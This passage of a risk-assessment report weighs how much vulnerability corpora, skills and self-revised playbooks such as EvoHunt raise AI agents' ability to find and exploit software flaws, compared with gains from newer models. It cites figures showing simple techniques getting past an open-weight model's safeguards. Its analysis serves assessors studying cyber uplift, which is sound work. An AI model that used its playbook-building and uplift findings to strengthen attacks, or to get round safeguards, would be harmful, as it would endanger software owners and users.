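The largest gain was in avoiding destructive actions. That gain and the gains in documentation and guarding against unintended use make up about 40 percent of the improvement. The score for attacking the right flaw rose by only about a quarter of a point out of five. The gain in reproducibility is more worrying, but GPT-5.2 judged that score, too, by reading the code.

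The model's score fell from 13.53 to 10.18 on 22 path traversal flaws, a simpler kind of flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. *Feyospace-v1* gives another example of training that lowered a score. Two teams further trained the same Qwen3.5 model, mainly for coding. The original model scored 19.68 percent on the capture-the-flag benchmark, while one team's version scored 23.40 percent and the other's scored 4.79 percent.

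Chen and colleagues supplied the public description and advisory for each test flaw, so their results don't apply to finding unknown flaws. Qwen3-30B, a larger model from the same family, scored 10.44 on the remote-code flaws without extra training, so an attacker with enough hardware to run it would have no reason to train the smaller model for this task. The training could still matter to someone with very limited hardware, or to someone who trained a stronger model on the same data, though the study didn't test the latter.

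### Records that a current model lacks

Current models have already learned most public lessons about common flaws, as tanweai found with the WooYun plug-in's testing methods. Later models also learn from new write-ups. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) notes that challenges designed to resist AI lose their protection as write-ups of them enter training data. A corpus is therefore more likely to give an attacker new information if its records are private, recent, product-specific or rare in the training data.

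Private records include a testing firm's reports to its clients and unpublished submissions to a bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws. They may explain how an expert found a flaw as well as what it was. Recent records can describe a new type of attack that no model has yet trained on, but this advantage shrinks when the next model comes out, unless the records stay private.

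Product-specific records can reveal recurring mistakes that a general list of weaknesses leaves out. Suppose the invoice application uses a framework that checks permissions when it shows a page but not when it exports the page as a PDF. An attacker who read a record of this mistake in another company's application would know exactly what to try. The fourth group might include flaws in rare programming languages, industrial equipment or telecoms systems, where a model has less public material to learn from.

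None of these studies compares such records with ordinary public ones on a current frontier model, so this ranking is an inference. An assessor can check a particular corpus by removing the cause and the fix from a sample of its records and asking the model to supply them from a description of the software. If the model can do so, the record probably adds little information. The assessor should then use the records the model repeatedly fails on in an uplift test against new targets. The test should also include some records it answered correctly, because a model that can supply a lesson when asked may still not apply it during an audit.

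## Weighing skills and written audit procedures

Unlike a record of an old flaw, which gives a model an example, a skill or playbook gives it a procedure to follow. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how much a written procedure helps an agent attack software. In one, 36,000 tokens of security documentation made no clear difference to the agent's success. In the other, a playbook raised the number of working exploits from 4 to 23.

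### The 180-run study

The first result comes from Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues (2026), in *STRIATUM-CTF*, whose 180 runs Chacko and colleagues later reanalysed as a test of skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 capture-the-flag challenges, with an hour for each attempt and tools for taking programs apart and watching them run. It had to produce a working exploit that recovered the flag. The researchers gave it four different amounts of documentation and had it attempt every challenge three times with each:

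| Documentation | Tokens | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tools only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) |
| Lessons from earlier sessions | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) |
| A solving procedure with attack templates | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) |
| All of these, plus guides to the files | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) |

The success rate rises at every step, but if the documentation had no effect, variation at least this large would occur about 71 percent of the time. The confidence interval given earlier for the difference between the first and last rows, −6.8 to +24.6 percentage points, is also inconclusive.

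Most of the rise comes from one memory-corruption challenge, which the agent solved in all three attempts with the fullest documentation set and never with the others. On the other challenges, the agent succeeded in 36 of 42 attempts with the fullest set and 35 of 42 with the smallest. The fullest set may well have contained something the agent needed for the memory-corruption challenge, but one challenge can't show how often that happens.

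Extra documentation may also have hindered the agent. On the power_analysis_2 challenge, the agent succeeded three times with the smallest documentation set and once with the fullest. The operator noted that with the fullest set, the agent sometimes forgot things and ignored instructions. A real skill might cause less trouble because it loads in stages, while all of this documentation was in the context from the start.

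In another challenge, the agent had to work out a PIN from small differences in a program's response time. It succeeded twice with the attack templates, once with the fullest set, and never with the other two sets. Chacko and colleagues suggest that the lessons in the fullest set led the agent to choose an unsuitable method. But Hugglestone and colleagues report that the agent chose the same method when it had no guidance on timing attacks, so the lessons can't be the whole explanation. The two sets with templates also differed by only one successful run.

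### Feedback or a ceiling?

Chacko and colleagues hypothesize that the documentation added so little because written advice matters less when an agent's tools already give it fast, consistent and clearly structured feedback. For example, an agent testing the invoice application can request another customer's invoice and immediately see either the invoice or a refusal, so it doesn't need a manual to learn whether the attempt worked.

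If they are right, replacing structured tool results with raw text should make skills more useful. Skills should also help less on tasks with frequent, immediate checks than on tasks with rare or delayed ones. Advice that contradicts the feedback should do harm, but advice about things the tools can't reveal should still help.

The 180 runs can't test any of this because the agent had the same tools in all of them. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) nevertheless presents the relationship as proven and reports more than 120 tasks instead of 15.

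The other explanation is a ceiling, since the agent failed only 10 of 45 attempts with the smallest set. One way to allow for this is to calculate the normalised gain, which is the share of failures that the material removes:

g = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀),

where p₀ is the success rate without the material and p₁ is the rate with it. Here g is 4/10, or 40 percent. For comparison, the average in SkillsBench, a much larger test that found skills helpful, was 25.5 percent. An estimate based on ten failures is very uncertain, but it shows that the documentation's effect looks small partly because the challenges were easy for the agent.

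Hugglestone and colleagues also looked at the results without the nine challenges that the agent solved every time. On the remaining six, it succeeded in 8 of 18 attempts with the smallest set and 12 of 18 with the fullest. The gap grows to 22.2 percentage points only because the same four extra successes are divided by fewer attempts, and it is still not statistically significant.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could run an agent with and without a skill, using structured tools in half the runs and an ordinary command line in the other half. They should choose challenges that the agent solves about half the time. If feedback replaces advice, then

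(gain from the skill with a command line) − (gain from the skill with structured tools)

should be positive. If the ceiling was the problem, the skill should help with both kinds of tools. This would be a large experiment, because measuring a difference between two gains takes about four times as many runs as measuring a single gain of the same size. Chacko and colleagues say they are working towards such a test.

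### The wider pattern in SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and cybersecurity. Skills raised the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and harness from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points, but results got worse on 13 of the tasks.

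Short skills did better than long ones. Tasks with compact or standard-length documentation improved by 19.0 and 21.5 points, while those with exhaustive documentation improved by 0.7. This could explain why the largest set in the 180-run study helped so little. However, Li and colleagues compared different tasks, and people may have written longer documentation for tasks where a skill was less likely to help.

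The average gain on cybersecurity tasks was 18.9 points, but this covers only seven tasks. On one intrusion-detection task, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5 percent. If that task is among the seven, it accounts for 11.6 of the 18.9 points, and the other six improved by about 8.5 points on average. Detecting intrusions is also defensive work, so the result is weak evidence about break-ins.

SkillsBench provides limited support for the feedback hypothesis. Chacko and colleagues cited an older version, in which skills added 51.9 points in healthcare and only 4.5 in software engineering, where programmers' tools give quick feedback. The tasks have since changed, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores from different versions directly. In the current version, skills add 11.6 points in software engineering, still less than in most fields. Li and colleagues suggest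 instead that the gain is smaller because models have already learned more about software engineering in training.

The average gain in SkillsBench probably overstates how much a typical public skill would help an attacker. SkillsBench rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. It also supplied skills suited to each task, whereas in practice an agent has to choose from whatever skills are installed, as *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out. Some of the most successful skills also explained the exact file format the test required, which would not help in a break-in.

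When agents had to write their own skills first, their pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills on the three combinations that Li and colleagues tested this way. Some agents never found the skills they had written, and others wrote confident but incorrect advice. An attacker can't count on getting a useful skill just by asking a model for one. But the agents in this test had no chance to try out their skills and correct them.

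### How EvoHunt revised its playbooks

EvoHunt, the system that Wang and colleagues built, also has models write their own instructions, but it tests each revision on known flaws. It began with an empty playbook and 813 advisories from 2023 to 2025. The playbook then went through repeated rounds:

1. *Audit.* The agent audits up to ten new cases, taken in date order, along with a few similar old ones to check that it hasn't forgotten earlier lessons. It does this with both the best playbook so far and a proposed replacement.
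2. *Score.* A second agent, which unlike the first can see the advisories, scores how well the first agent identified each flaw and how well it reproduced it. Identification counts for 70 percent of the score and reproduction for 30 percent.
3. *Select.* The playbook with the higher score wins.
4. *Revise.* A third agent reads a report on the failures and edits the winning playbook to produce the next candidate.

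The revising agent had to turn failures into general guidance without naming projects or copying details from advisories. A playbook that listed the answers would have done well in training but been useless for finding later flaws.

Wang and colleagues ran this process once with GPT-5.4 and once with GLM-5.1. Each run ended with 38 accepted changes to the playbook, and the final versions were 1,616 and 2,177 lines long. They then stopped revising and tested the playbooks on the 371 held-back advisories. They also gave both playbooks, each with a short supplement to make it easier to follow, to two weaker models, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the second of which uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time.

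About a quarter of the projects in the test (51 of 201) had also appeared in training, though with different flaws. Familiarity with those projects could explain some of the improvement, despite the rule against naming them. An attacker could benefit in the same way, but only against familiar projects.

### What the playbooks changed

The table shows how many of the 371 target flaws each agent found and how many it exploited. The last column shows the share of false positives in a sample of each agent's other serious findings.

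| Agent | Playbook | Flaws found | Working exploits | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Security | Its own workflow | 34 | 13 | Not sampled |
| GPT-5.4 | Empty | 6 | 4 | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | From GPT-5.4 | 23 | 23 | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | Empty | 36 | 18 | 44.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | From GLM-5.1 | 42 | 31 | 44.8% |
| Qwen 27B | Empty | 9 | 8 | 20.0% |
| Qwen 27B | From GPT-5.4 | 19 | 17 | 28.6% |
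| Qwen 27B | From GLM-5.1 | 24 | 15 | 25.9% |
| Qwen 35B-A3B | Empty | 4 | 4 | 70.6% |
| Qwen 35B-A3B | From GPT-5.4 | 7 | 3 | 44.4% |
| Qwen 35B-A3B | From GLM-5.1 | 17 | 7 | 65.4% |

The evidence is strongest for GPT-5.4. With its playbook, it exploited 21 flaws it had not exploited before and failed on two it had previously exploited. If the playbook made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 15,000 trials. GLM-5.1 gained 23 exploits and lost 10, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 28 trials.

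The totals for flaws found also combine gains and losses. GLM-5.1's total rose from 36 to 42 because it found 26 new flaws but missed 20 that it had found with the empty playbook. Wang and colleagues suggest that a playbook can narrow the search so much that the agent misses flaws it would otherwise have found by chance. But each agent audited each case only once per playbook, and a second run with the same playbook would also have found some new flaws and missed some that the first run found.

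The playbooks helped the weaker models more with finding flaws than with exploiting them. With GLM-5.1's playbook, Qwen 27B found 24 flaws instead of 9, gaining 22 and losing 7. If the playbook had no effect, a split that uneven would occur about once in 120 trials. The model's working exploits rose from 8 to 15, but it exploited none of the original 8 flaws, and a split of 15 gained to 8 lost would occur by chance about one time in five. The lighter Qwen model found 17 flaws instead of 4 and exploited 7 instead of 4. With GPT-5.4's playbook, it exploited 3.

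GPT-5.4's playbook keeps the search narrow and requires proof, and GPT-5.4 had a working exploit for every target flaw it found using it. GLM-5.1's playbook has the agent keep searching after it finds something and allows weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues think this second approach suits weak models better because it spells out decisions they can't make reliably. But models using it also report more flaws they haven't managed to exploit. An attacker could still make use of those reports by giving them to a stronger model.

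An attacker may also be satisfied with flaws other than the target. With its playbook, GLM-5.1 reported 370 other serious findings, compared with 211 before. Judging by the false-positive rates, about 204 of the 370 and 117 of the 211 were real. For GPT-5.4, the estimated number of real flaws rose from about 20 to 97. These increases are much larger than the increases in target flaws found, so counting only target flaws may greatly understate the playbooks' value to an attacker. The estimates are rough because each false-positive rate comes from only 15 to 29 findings. Some flaws may also be counted more than once, since several test cases could come from the same project.

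EvoHunt has also led to 28 confirmed reports of flaws in 18 open-source projects, including one that had been in a database library for about ten years. Sixteen were denial-of-service flaws, which let someone crash or stall a program but usually don't give them access to data. These reports show that the system can find unknown flaws, but Wang and colleagues don't say how many it would have found without a playbook.

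GPT-5.4 was the judge, and people reviewed only a sample of its verdicts in depth. Each playbook also comes from a single training run, so another run might produce a better or worse one.

A bigger problem for estimating uplift is the choice of baseline. GPT-5.4 with an empty playbook found only 6 target flaws, fewer than the much weaker Qwen 27B, while OpenAI's own scanner found 34. GPT-5.4 could probably have found more but had too little guidance. A half-page prompt that any attacker could write might have produced some of the improvement, but Wang and colleagues didn't test one.

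### What a playbook costs to make

An attacker who can't download a playbook could make one. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on GPT-5.4's playbook and $580 on GLM-5.1's, using four accounts for each model for a month. The accounts were fixed-price subscriptions, and paying by the token could have cost more.

The figure excludes the researchers' time and the work of building test cases that run locally. Wang and colleagues have released their benchmark materials, which would save a later team much of that work. A published playbook therefore saves a well-funded group some time and a little money, but it gives an amateur something they might never have built themselves.

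Attackers could also start from an existing skill instead of writing one. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 public skills on 100 Linux kernel flaws, using four models. The agent was told which files to inspect, but it named the right function, line and type of flaw in only 11.1 percent of 14,800 runs. The success rate ranged from 3 percent with the worst skill to 15.75 percent with the best. The study included no runs without a skill, so it is unclear whether even the best one helped.

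Xue and colleagues then revised five of the better skills in a loop similar to EvoHunt's. On 100 new flaws, the average success rate rose from 6.05 percent to 11.20 percent after revision. During the revisions, 37 of the 44 additional successes came from the first round, so an attacker might get most of the benefit quickly. But the agents only had to identify flaws, and EvoHunt's results with the Qwen models show that the number of exploits may not rise as much.

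The new flaws also seem to have been harder. Four of the five skills scored at least 15 percent on the first set, but none of the original versions averaged more than 6.75 percent on the second. An assessor therefore can't learn much from a skill's success rate without details of the flaws it was tested on.

### Do weak models gain most?

shad0wmazt3r tested skills on eleven model configurations and found that the weaker ones improved while the stronger ones got worse. Each configuration looked at 20 short pieces of code and tried to name the flaw, in three runs with skills and three without. For the four weakest, the average F1 score rose by 0.066. For the three strongest, it fell by 0.038. Overall, six configurations improved and five got worse, and the average change was only about 0.01.

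Regression to the mean could produce much of the reported correlation of −0.81. The eleven configurations also come from only six models, some tested at different levels of reasoning effort. With skills, GPT-5.4-nano gained 0.05 at low effort, lost 0.06 at medium and gained 0.03 at high. There is no obvious reason why skills would hurt only at medium effort, so changes of this size are probably noise, and most of the reported effects are no larger.

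Other studies don't show the same pattern. Across the 18 combinations in SkillsBench, the correlation between the pass rate without skills and the gain from skills is about −0.03. The weakest model gained least, and models near the middle gained most. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), stronger models gained more when a solution had to meet every requirement to pass, with a correlation of 0.97. When partial success also counted, the gains were similar across models. Regression to the mean lowers such correlations, so it can't explain the 0.97.

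The revised Linux skills also helped stronger models more. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 8.6 to 18.4 percent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 3.4 to 4.4 percent. Following a skill takes ability, and a demanding procedure can make a weaker model perform worse. In one task described in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), DeepSeek succeeded in all three attempts without skills and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT succeeded every time with the same skills.

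Testing a skill on one model may therefore reveal little about its effect on another. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) compared four models on 117 pairs of skills and web-development projects, and found almost no correlation between the models' gains. Random variation between runs would weaken those correlations, so the true effects may be more consistent across models than they look. Even so, someone assessing a security skill should test it on each model that attackers are likely to use, including cheap open-weight ones.

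The grading method can also make a skill look better than it is. In shad0wmazt3r's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly worse at identifying flaws when it used skills, but its reports scored much higher for quality. An assessor who judged the model by its reports might conclude that the skills had made it a better attacker.

### Why the results differ

The two main studies conflict less than they appear to. GPT-5.4's playbook raised its rate of working exploits by 5.1 percentage points. The 180-run study found a larger difference, 8.9 points, but it was too uncertain to count as an effect. Wang and colleagues could detect the smaller improvement because they used 371 cases instead of 15 challenges, and because GPT-5.4 rarely succeeded without the playbook. All the changes in working exploits in the EvoHunt table fall within the 180-run study's confidence interval.

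The benefit also depends on how hard the task is. In *RedAct* (2026), reusing logs of an agent's earlier tasks raised success scores by 2.1 to 2.7 percent on easy tasks and by 6.5 to 10.5 percent on hard ones. If a task is too hard, however, a weak model may fail even with a good skill. *Beyond Gain* (2026) recommends checking the success rate without the skill to distinguish this case from one in which the model no longer needs the skill. A skill that doesn't help a weak model on such a task might become useful to attackers when they switch to a stronger model.

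The tasks also require different kinds of decisions. A capture-the-flag challenge is guaranteed to have a way in, and finding the flag confirms success. In an audit of a real project, the agent has to decide where to look and whether to continue after finding something. Running the program can show that an exploit works, but not whether another file contains a more serious flaw. A playbook can help with these decisions, which may be why playbooks helped more in the audits. The short pieces of code in shad0wmazt3r's test required no search, and strong models could already name most of the flaws.

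If an attacker gives a strong agent one page of the invoice application and two test accounts, the agent will probably try opening the other customer's invoice even without a skill. If the attacker gives it the whole application, with hundreds of pages, a playbook could keep it from stopping after the first minor flaw. A weak agent with the same playbook might find the page with the missing check but fail to write a working exploit.

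## Telling the effect of supplied material from general progress in models

An attacker who succeeds more often this year than last may have a better playbook, a better model or both. Separating the two effects requires testing a weaker and a stronger model, each with and without the playbook. EvoHunt reports all four results for Qwen 27B and GLM-5.1, and they are comparable because Wang and colleagues ran both models in the same harness, OpenCode. GPT-5.4 can't be included in this comparison because it ran in Codex, which let it fill about 28 percent more context before condensing it, so any difference from the other two could come from the harness.

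### Changing one thing at a time

The table shows how many of the 371 target flaws each model found with an empty playbook and with the one that EvoHunt developed using GLM-5.1.

| | Empty playbook | GLM-5.1's playbook | Added by the playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 9 | 24 | 15 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36 | 42 | 6 |
| Added by the stronger model | 27 | 18 | −9 |

Without a playbook, switching from Qwen 27B to GLM-5.1 adds 27 flaws, nearly twice as many as giving Qwen 27B the playbook. The playbook adds 15 to the weaker model's total and only 6 to the stronger one's. The difference between those two gains is the interaction:

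(42 − 36) − (24 − 9) = −9.

A negative interaction means that the gains partly substitute for each other. Alone, the playbook raises the count by 15 flaws and the better model raises it by 27, but together they raise it by 33 instead of 42. With a positive interaction, the combined gain would be more than 42.

The playbook's share of the 33 flaws depends on the order of the changes. It adds 6 (18 percent) if the attacker switches models first and 15 (45 percent) if the playbook comes first. An assessor should therefore start from what the attacker already has. For someone who already runs GLM-5.1, the playbook adds 6 flaws, regardless of how many it added for Qwen 27B.

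Working exploits show the opposite pattern. The playbook raised Qwen 27B's count from 8 to 15 and GLM-5.1's from 18 to 31. Without the playbook, GLM-5.1, the stronger model, produced 10 more exploits than Qwen 27B. The playbook added 7 exploits for Qwen 27B and 13 for GLM-5.1, so the interaction is +6. On a ratio scale, however, Qwen 27B gained slightly more, because the playbook multiplied its count by 1.9 and GLM-5.1's by 1.7. The number of added exploits is usually a better guide to harm than the ratio, because an attacker can use each extra exploit.

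Neither interaction is distinguishable from zero. If the two models' gains and losses are independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals run from about −26 to +8 for flaws found and from −9 to +21 for exploits. A test would need about 2,700 flaws to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction proportionally as large as the one for flaws found.

### How much of the gap a playbook closes

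The same results show how close the playbook brings the weaker model to the stronger one's unaided score. For flaws found, the share of the gap that it closes is

(24 − 9) / (36 − 9) = 15/27 = 56 percent.

The share is quite different for other measures:

| | Qwen 27B, empty | Qwen 27B, playbook | GLM-5.1, empty | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target flaws found | 9 | 24 | 36 | 56% |
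| Working exploits | 8 | 15 | 18 | 70% |
| Other serious flaws (estimated) | 13 | 144 | 117 | about 125% |

The last row covers real flaws other than the targets, estimated from the false-positive rates in the samples. By this measure, the weaker model with the playbook overtook the stronger model without it. That would matter to an attacker who wants any way in, but these rough estimates are the least certain numbers in the table.

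The other two shares are also rough. Even if the gap in flaws found were exactly 27, the share could be anywhere from 17 to 94 percent because of sampling error in the playbook's gain. For exploits, the playbook might have closed none of the gap or more than all of it. The share also depends on which playbook is used. GPT-5.4's playbook closed 37 percent of the same gap in flaws found but 90 percent of the gap in exploits. With GLM-5.1's playbook, the lighter Qwen model closed 41 percent of its own gap in flaws found and 21 percent of its gap in exploits.

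Wang and colleagues also gave each Qwen model an adapter, which GLM-5.1 did not receive. Each adapter was a short supplement about where that model tended to depart from the procedure, and they had revised it using training cases. The gain of 15 flaws is therefore due to the playbook and adapter together, and an attacker who downloads only the playbook may gain less. Running Qwen 27B with the playbook alone would show how much less.

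The 27 flaws that the stronger model adds are not a pure measure of progress over time either. GLM-5.1 is much larger than Qwen 27B, with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active at a time, and its training data may have included a few of the test flaws. Comparing successive models from the same developer would measure progress better.

Some of the difference between successive models may also come from specialised training rather than general progress. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. The model outscored Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but trailed both on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits. In a two-by-two comparison, any gain from this training would count as an effect of the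 model, even if some of the practice tasks came from a vulnerability corpus.

### Differences in kind

A playbook and a better model can add the same number of exploits and still create different risks:

| | Playbook, skill or corpus | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Mostly the tasks it describes | Many tasks at once |
| Cost to create | $580 to $800 in subscriptions for an EvoHunt playbook | A training run that few organisations can afford |
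| Updating | Anyone can edit the text and use it immediately | The developer has to train and release a new version |
| Copying | Trivial | Impossible for users of a closed model; a download for an open-weight one |
| Recall | Impossible once people have copies | Possible for a closed model only |
| Inspection | Anyone can read the text | People have to test the model's behaviour |

Broad improvement matters most for attacks with many stages. AISI's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A playbook for auditing source code might help with a few of these steps, while a better model can improve at all of them. An assessor who measures only how well a model finds flaws will therefore tend to underestimate what a new model adds to a whole attack.

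A playbook is also easier to correct. Wang and colleagues kept every revision of EvoHunt's playbooks, so they could undo a bad change by restoring an earlier one. But a playbook suits a particular version of a model and can lose some of its effect when the provider updates the model, so the assessor should repeat the test after an update.

Reading a playbook helps an assessor see what kind of help it offers. GLM-5.1's playbook has eight reminders to keep looking for other types of flaw after finding one, and three points at which the agent must search again. GPT-5.4's limits the agent to considering three to six parts of the program. A reader could predict from the text that the first would produce more findings, which it did, but not that GPT-5.4's playbook would leave the lighter Qwen model with one fewer exploit than it had without a playbook.

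### How far open-weight models trail

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry compared open-weight and closed models on Epoch's cybersecurity index. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Other estimates are similar but depend on the test. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on simulated networks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The July estimate still broadly held in December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese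 company Moonshot AI, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Kimi's weights became available in November.

The lag is shorter for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. An assessor who used the 93-day figure for cybersecurity would expect attackers to get a given ability sooner than Barry's figures imply.

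A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July an earlier Kimi model, K3, failed to run its own code on any of 41 ExploitBench targets, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. A model can be a few months behind on average and still be unable to do the most dangerous task. When a later open-weight model can do it, the change may be sudden.

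### Do better models make supplied material redundant?

Uren (2026) argued in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over Anthropic's Mythos models moot, because attackers would soon have similar abilities. The argument seems to apply even more strongly to a corpus of old flaws. If next year's model can find the missing ownership check in the invoice application by itself, withholding a page about ownership checks protects people only briefly.

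Recent models find many vulnerabilities without a vulnerability corpus being the obvious reason. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities, some about 40 years old, in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). In the EvoHunt test, GLM-5.1 with an empty playbook found two more target flaws than Codex Security, a commercial scanner, and gave the judge only 447 findings to check, compared with the scanner's 1,601.

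But a large number of discoveries doesn't show that supplied material would add nothing, because the model may have missed many other flaws. Even with its playbook, GLM-5.1 missed 329 of the 371 target flaws, and better advice could help it find some of those. The Firefox and Zhipu figures also come from the models' developers, and neither includes a comparison of results with and without a corpus.

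The software around a model can also make up for some of its weaknesses. The security company Aisle claimed in June that its agent system was outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Aisle sells the system, so its claim needs an independent test, but a good harness and good instructions may well let a weaker model outperform a stronger one on some tasks.

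The argument is more convincing for general lessons found across the public web, such as the WooYun plug-in's testing methods, which Claude already knew. It is less convincing for advice on dividing up a long audit, since GPT-5.4 knew plenty about security and still produced 19 more exploits when given a playbook. It fails for facts that a model has no way to learn, such as which of a firm's pages has an unpatched flaw.

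### Does it bring dangerous abilities forward?

The opposite worry is that supplied material lets attackers with cheap or open-weight models reach a dangerous level before the models would get there by themselves. If a closed model leads by L months, progress is steady, and a playbook closes a share s of the gap, the playbook brings the closed model's unaided level forward by

s × L.

Applying EvoHunt's 56 percent to a lag of six and a half months gives about three and a half months. This is only an illustration, because EvoHunt compared two open-weight models. The uncertainty in the 56 percent alone means the figure could be anywhere from about one month to six.

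A few months can matter to defenders. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when people with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models without safeguards. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview for this purpose, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). A published playbook could shorten this preparation time for the kinds of flaw it covers.

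Defenders can use the playbook as well. If they run GLM-5.1 while attackers run Qwen 27B, the defenders find 27 more of the target flaws when neither side uses the playbook, and 18 more when both do. But their lead in working exploits grows from 10 to 16. So a playbook doesn't necessarily help the side with the weaker model catch up, especially since defenders can use the extra exploits to prove which flaws need fixing first.

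The case for a large effect is also weaker if the level of skill that the playbook lets a model reach sooner isn't dangerous. GLM-5.1 could exploit almost none of the flaws in ExploitGym, so matching it is a modest achievement. EvoHunt's results don't show whether a playbook could raise an open-weight model to the level of Mythos Preview, which did far better on ExploitGym. Exploiting a memory error requires long and precise reasoning, and written advice may not be enough for a model that can't do it.

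The cheaper model also did not make working exploits much cheaper. Wang and colleagues estimate a median cost per case of $0.80 for Qwen 27B and $1.60 for GLM-5.1, both using the same playbook. If those were also the average costs, each working exploit would cost about $20 with Qwen 27B and $19 with GLM-5.1, because Qwen 27B succeeds about half as often. Qwen 27B's main advantage is that it needs less hardware, which matters to someone who wants to run it privately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models within a year.

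New open-weight models can reduce costs much more. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on tasks that both models solved every time. For the older Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. These savings required no playbook, though they may not extend to harder attacks because the tasks were easy for these models.

General progress in models also limits how long supplied material makes a difference. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits autonomously. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged it the most capable open-weight model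 for cybersecurity. An attacker who couldn't get a good playbook in April could have waited for this model. The playbook would still have mattered for attacks in the meantime, and it might also have helped the new model.

### When the gains compound

A strong model can write the material that a weaker one uses. Once GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 had produced their playbooks, the Qwen models could reuse them with no further calls to the stronger models, so the playbooks would still work if a provider later withdrew those models. With GPT-5.4's playbook, Qwen 27B produced 17 working exploits instead of 8, just below the 18 that GLM-5.1 produced unaided.

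The weaker model seems to improve most easily at judging its own findings. With an empty playbook, 9.8 percent of Qwen 27B's findings passed the judge's test for a serious flaw. GPT-5.4's playbook raised this to 28.5 percent and GLM-5.1's to 53.7 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules for comparing and rejecting findings carry over well, while reasoning, tool use and management of a long context depend more on the model. This suggests that an attacker would benefit most from a strong model's playbook when most of the work is checking false alarms.

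New or private information also compounds with model progress, because a better model can do more with it. In the earlier section on particular flaws, the gain was e(1 − f), where e is the chance of exploiting a known flaw and f is the chance of finding it unaided. Suppose an older agent exploits 20 percent of the flaws it learns about and would find 10 percent by itself. The information adds 18 percentage points. If a newer agent exploits 60 percent and finds 20 percent, the same information adds 48 points. If the newer agent still exploits 60 percent but finds 80 percent unaided, the gain falls to 12 points. Progress therefore makes the information more valuable until models become good at finding the same flaws themselves.

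Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, gave six Claude models the same 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The agents had a shell and a text editor but no internet access, and the researchers turned off the safeguards on the public models. Opus 4.5 produced an input that crashed the unpatched engine for 2 of the patches, Opus 4.8 for 11, and Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 was larger for working exploits. It built 8, Opus 4.8 built 2, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built 1 each, and the other two models built none.

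The results for Windows were more extreme. Both models were given the same 21 kernel patches in compiled form. Sonnet 4.6 crashed the unpatched version with 13 of the flaws, and Mythos Preview did so with 18. Only Mythos Preview went on to take full control of the machine, which it did with eight of the flaws at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

Xiao and colleagues didn't test the models without the patches, so their study lacks a full two-by-two comparison. But each model would probably have found few of these particular flaws unaided in the same time. If so, replacing either the patches or the model with what attackers had a year earlier would have prevented most of Mythos Preview's eight Firefox exploits.

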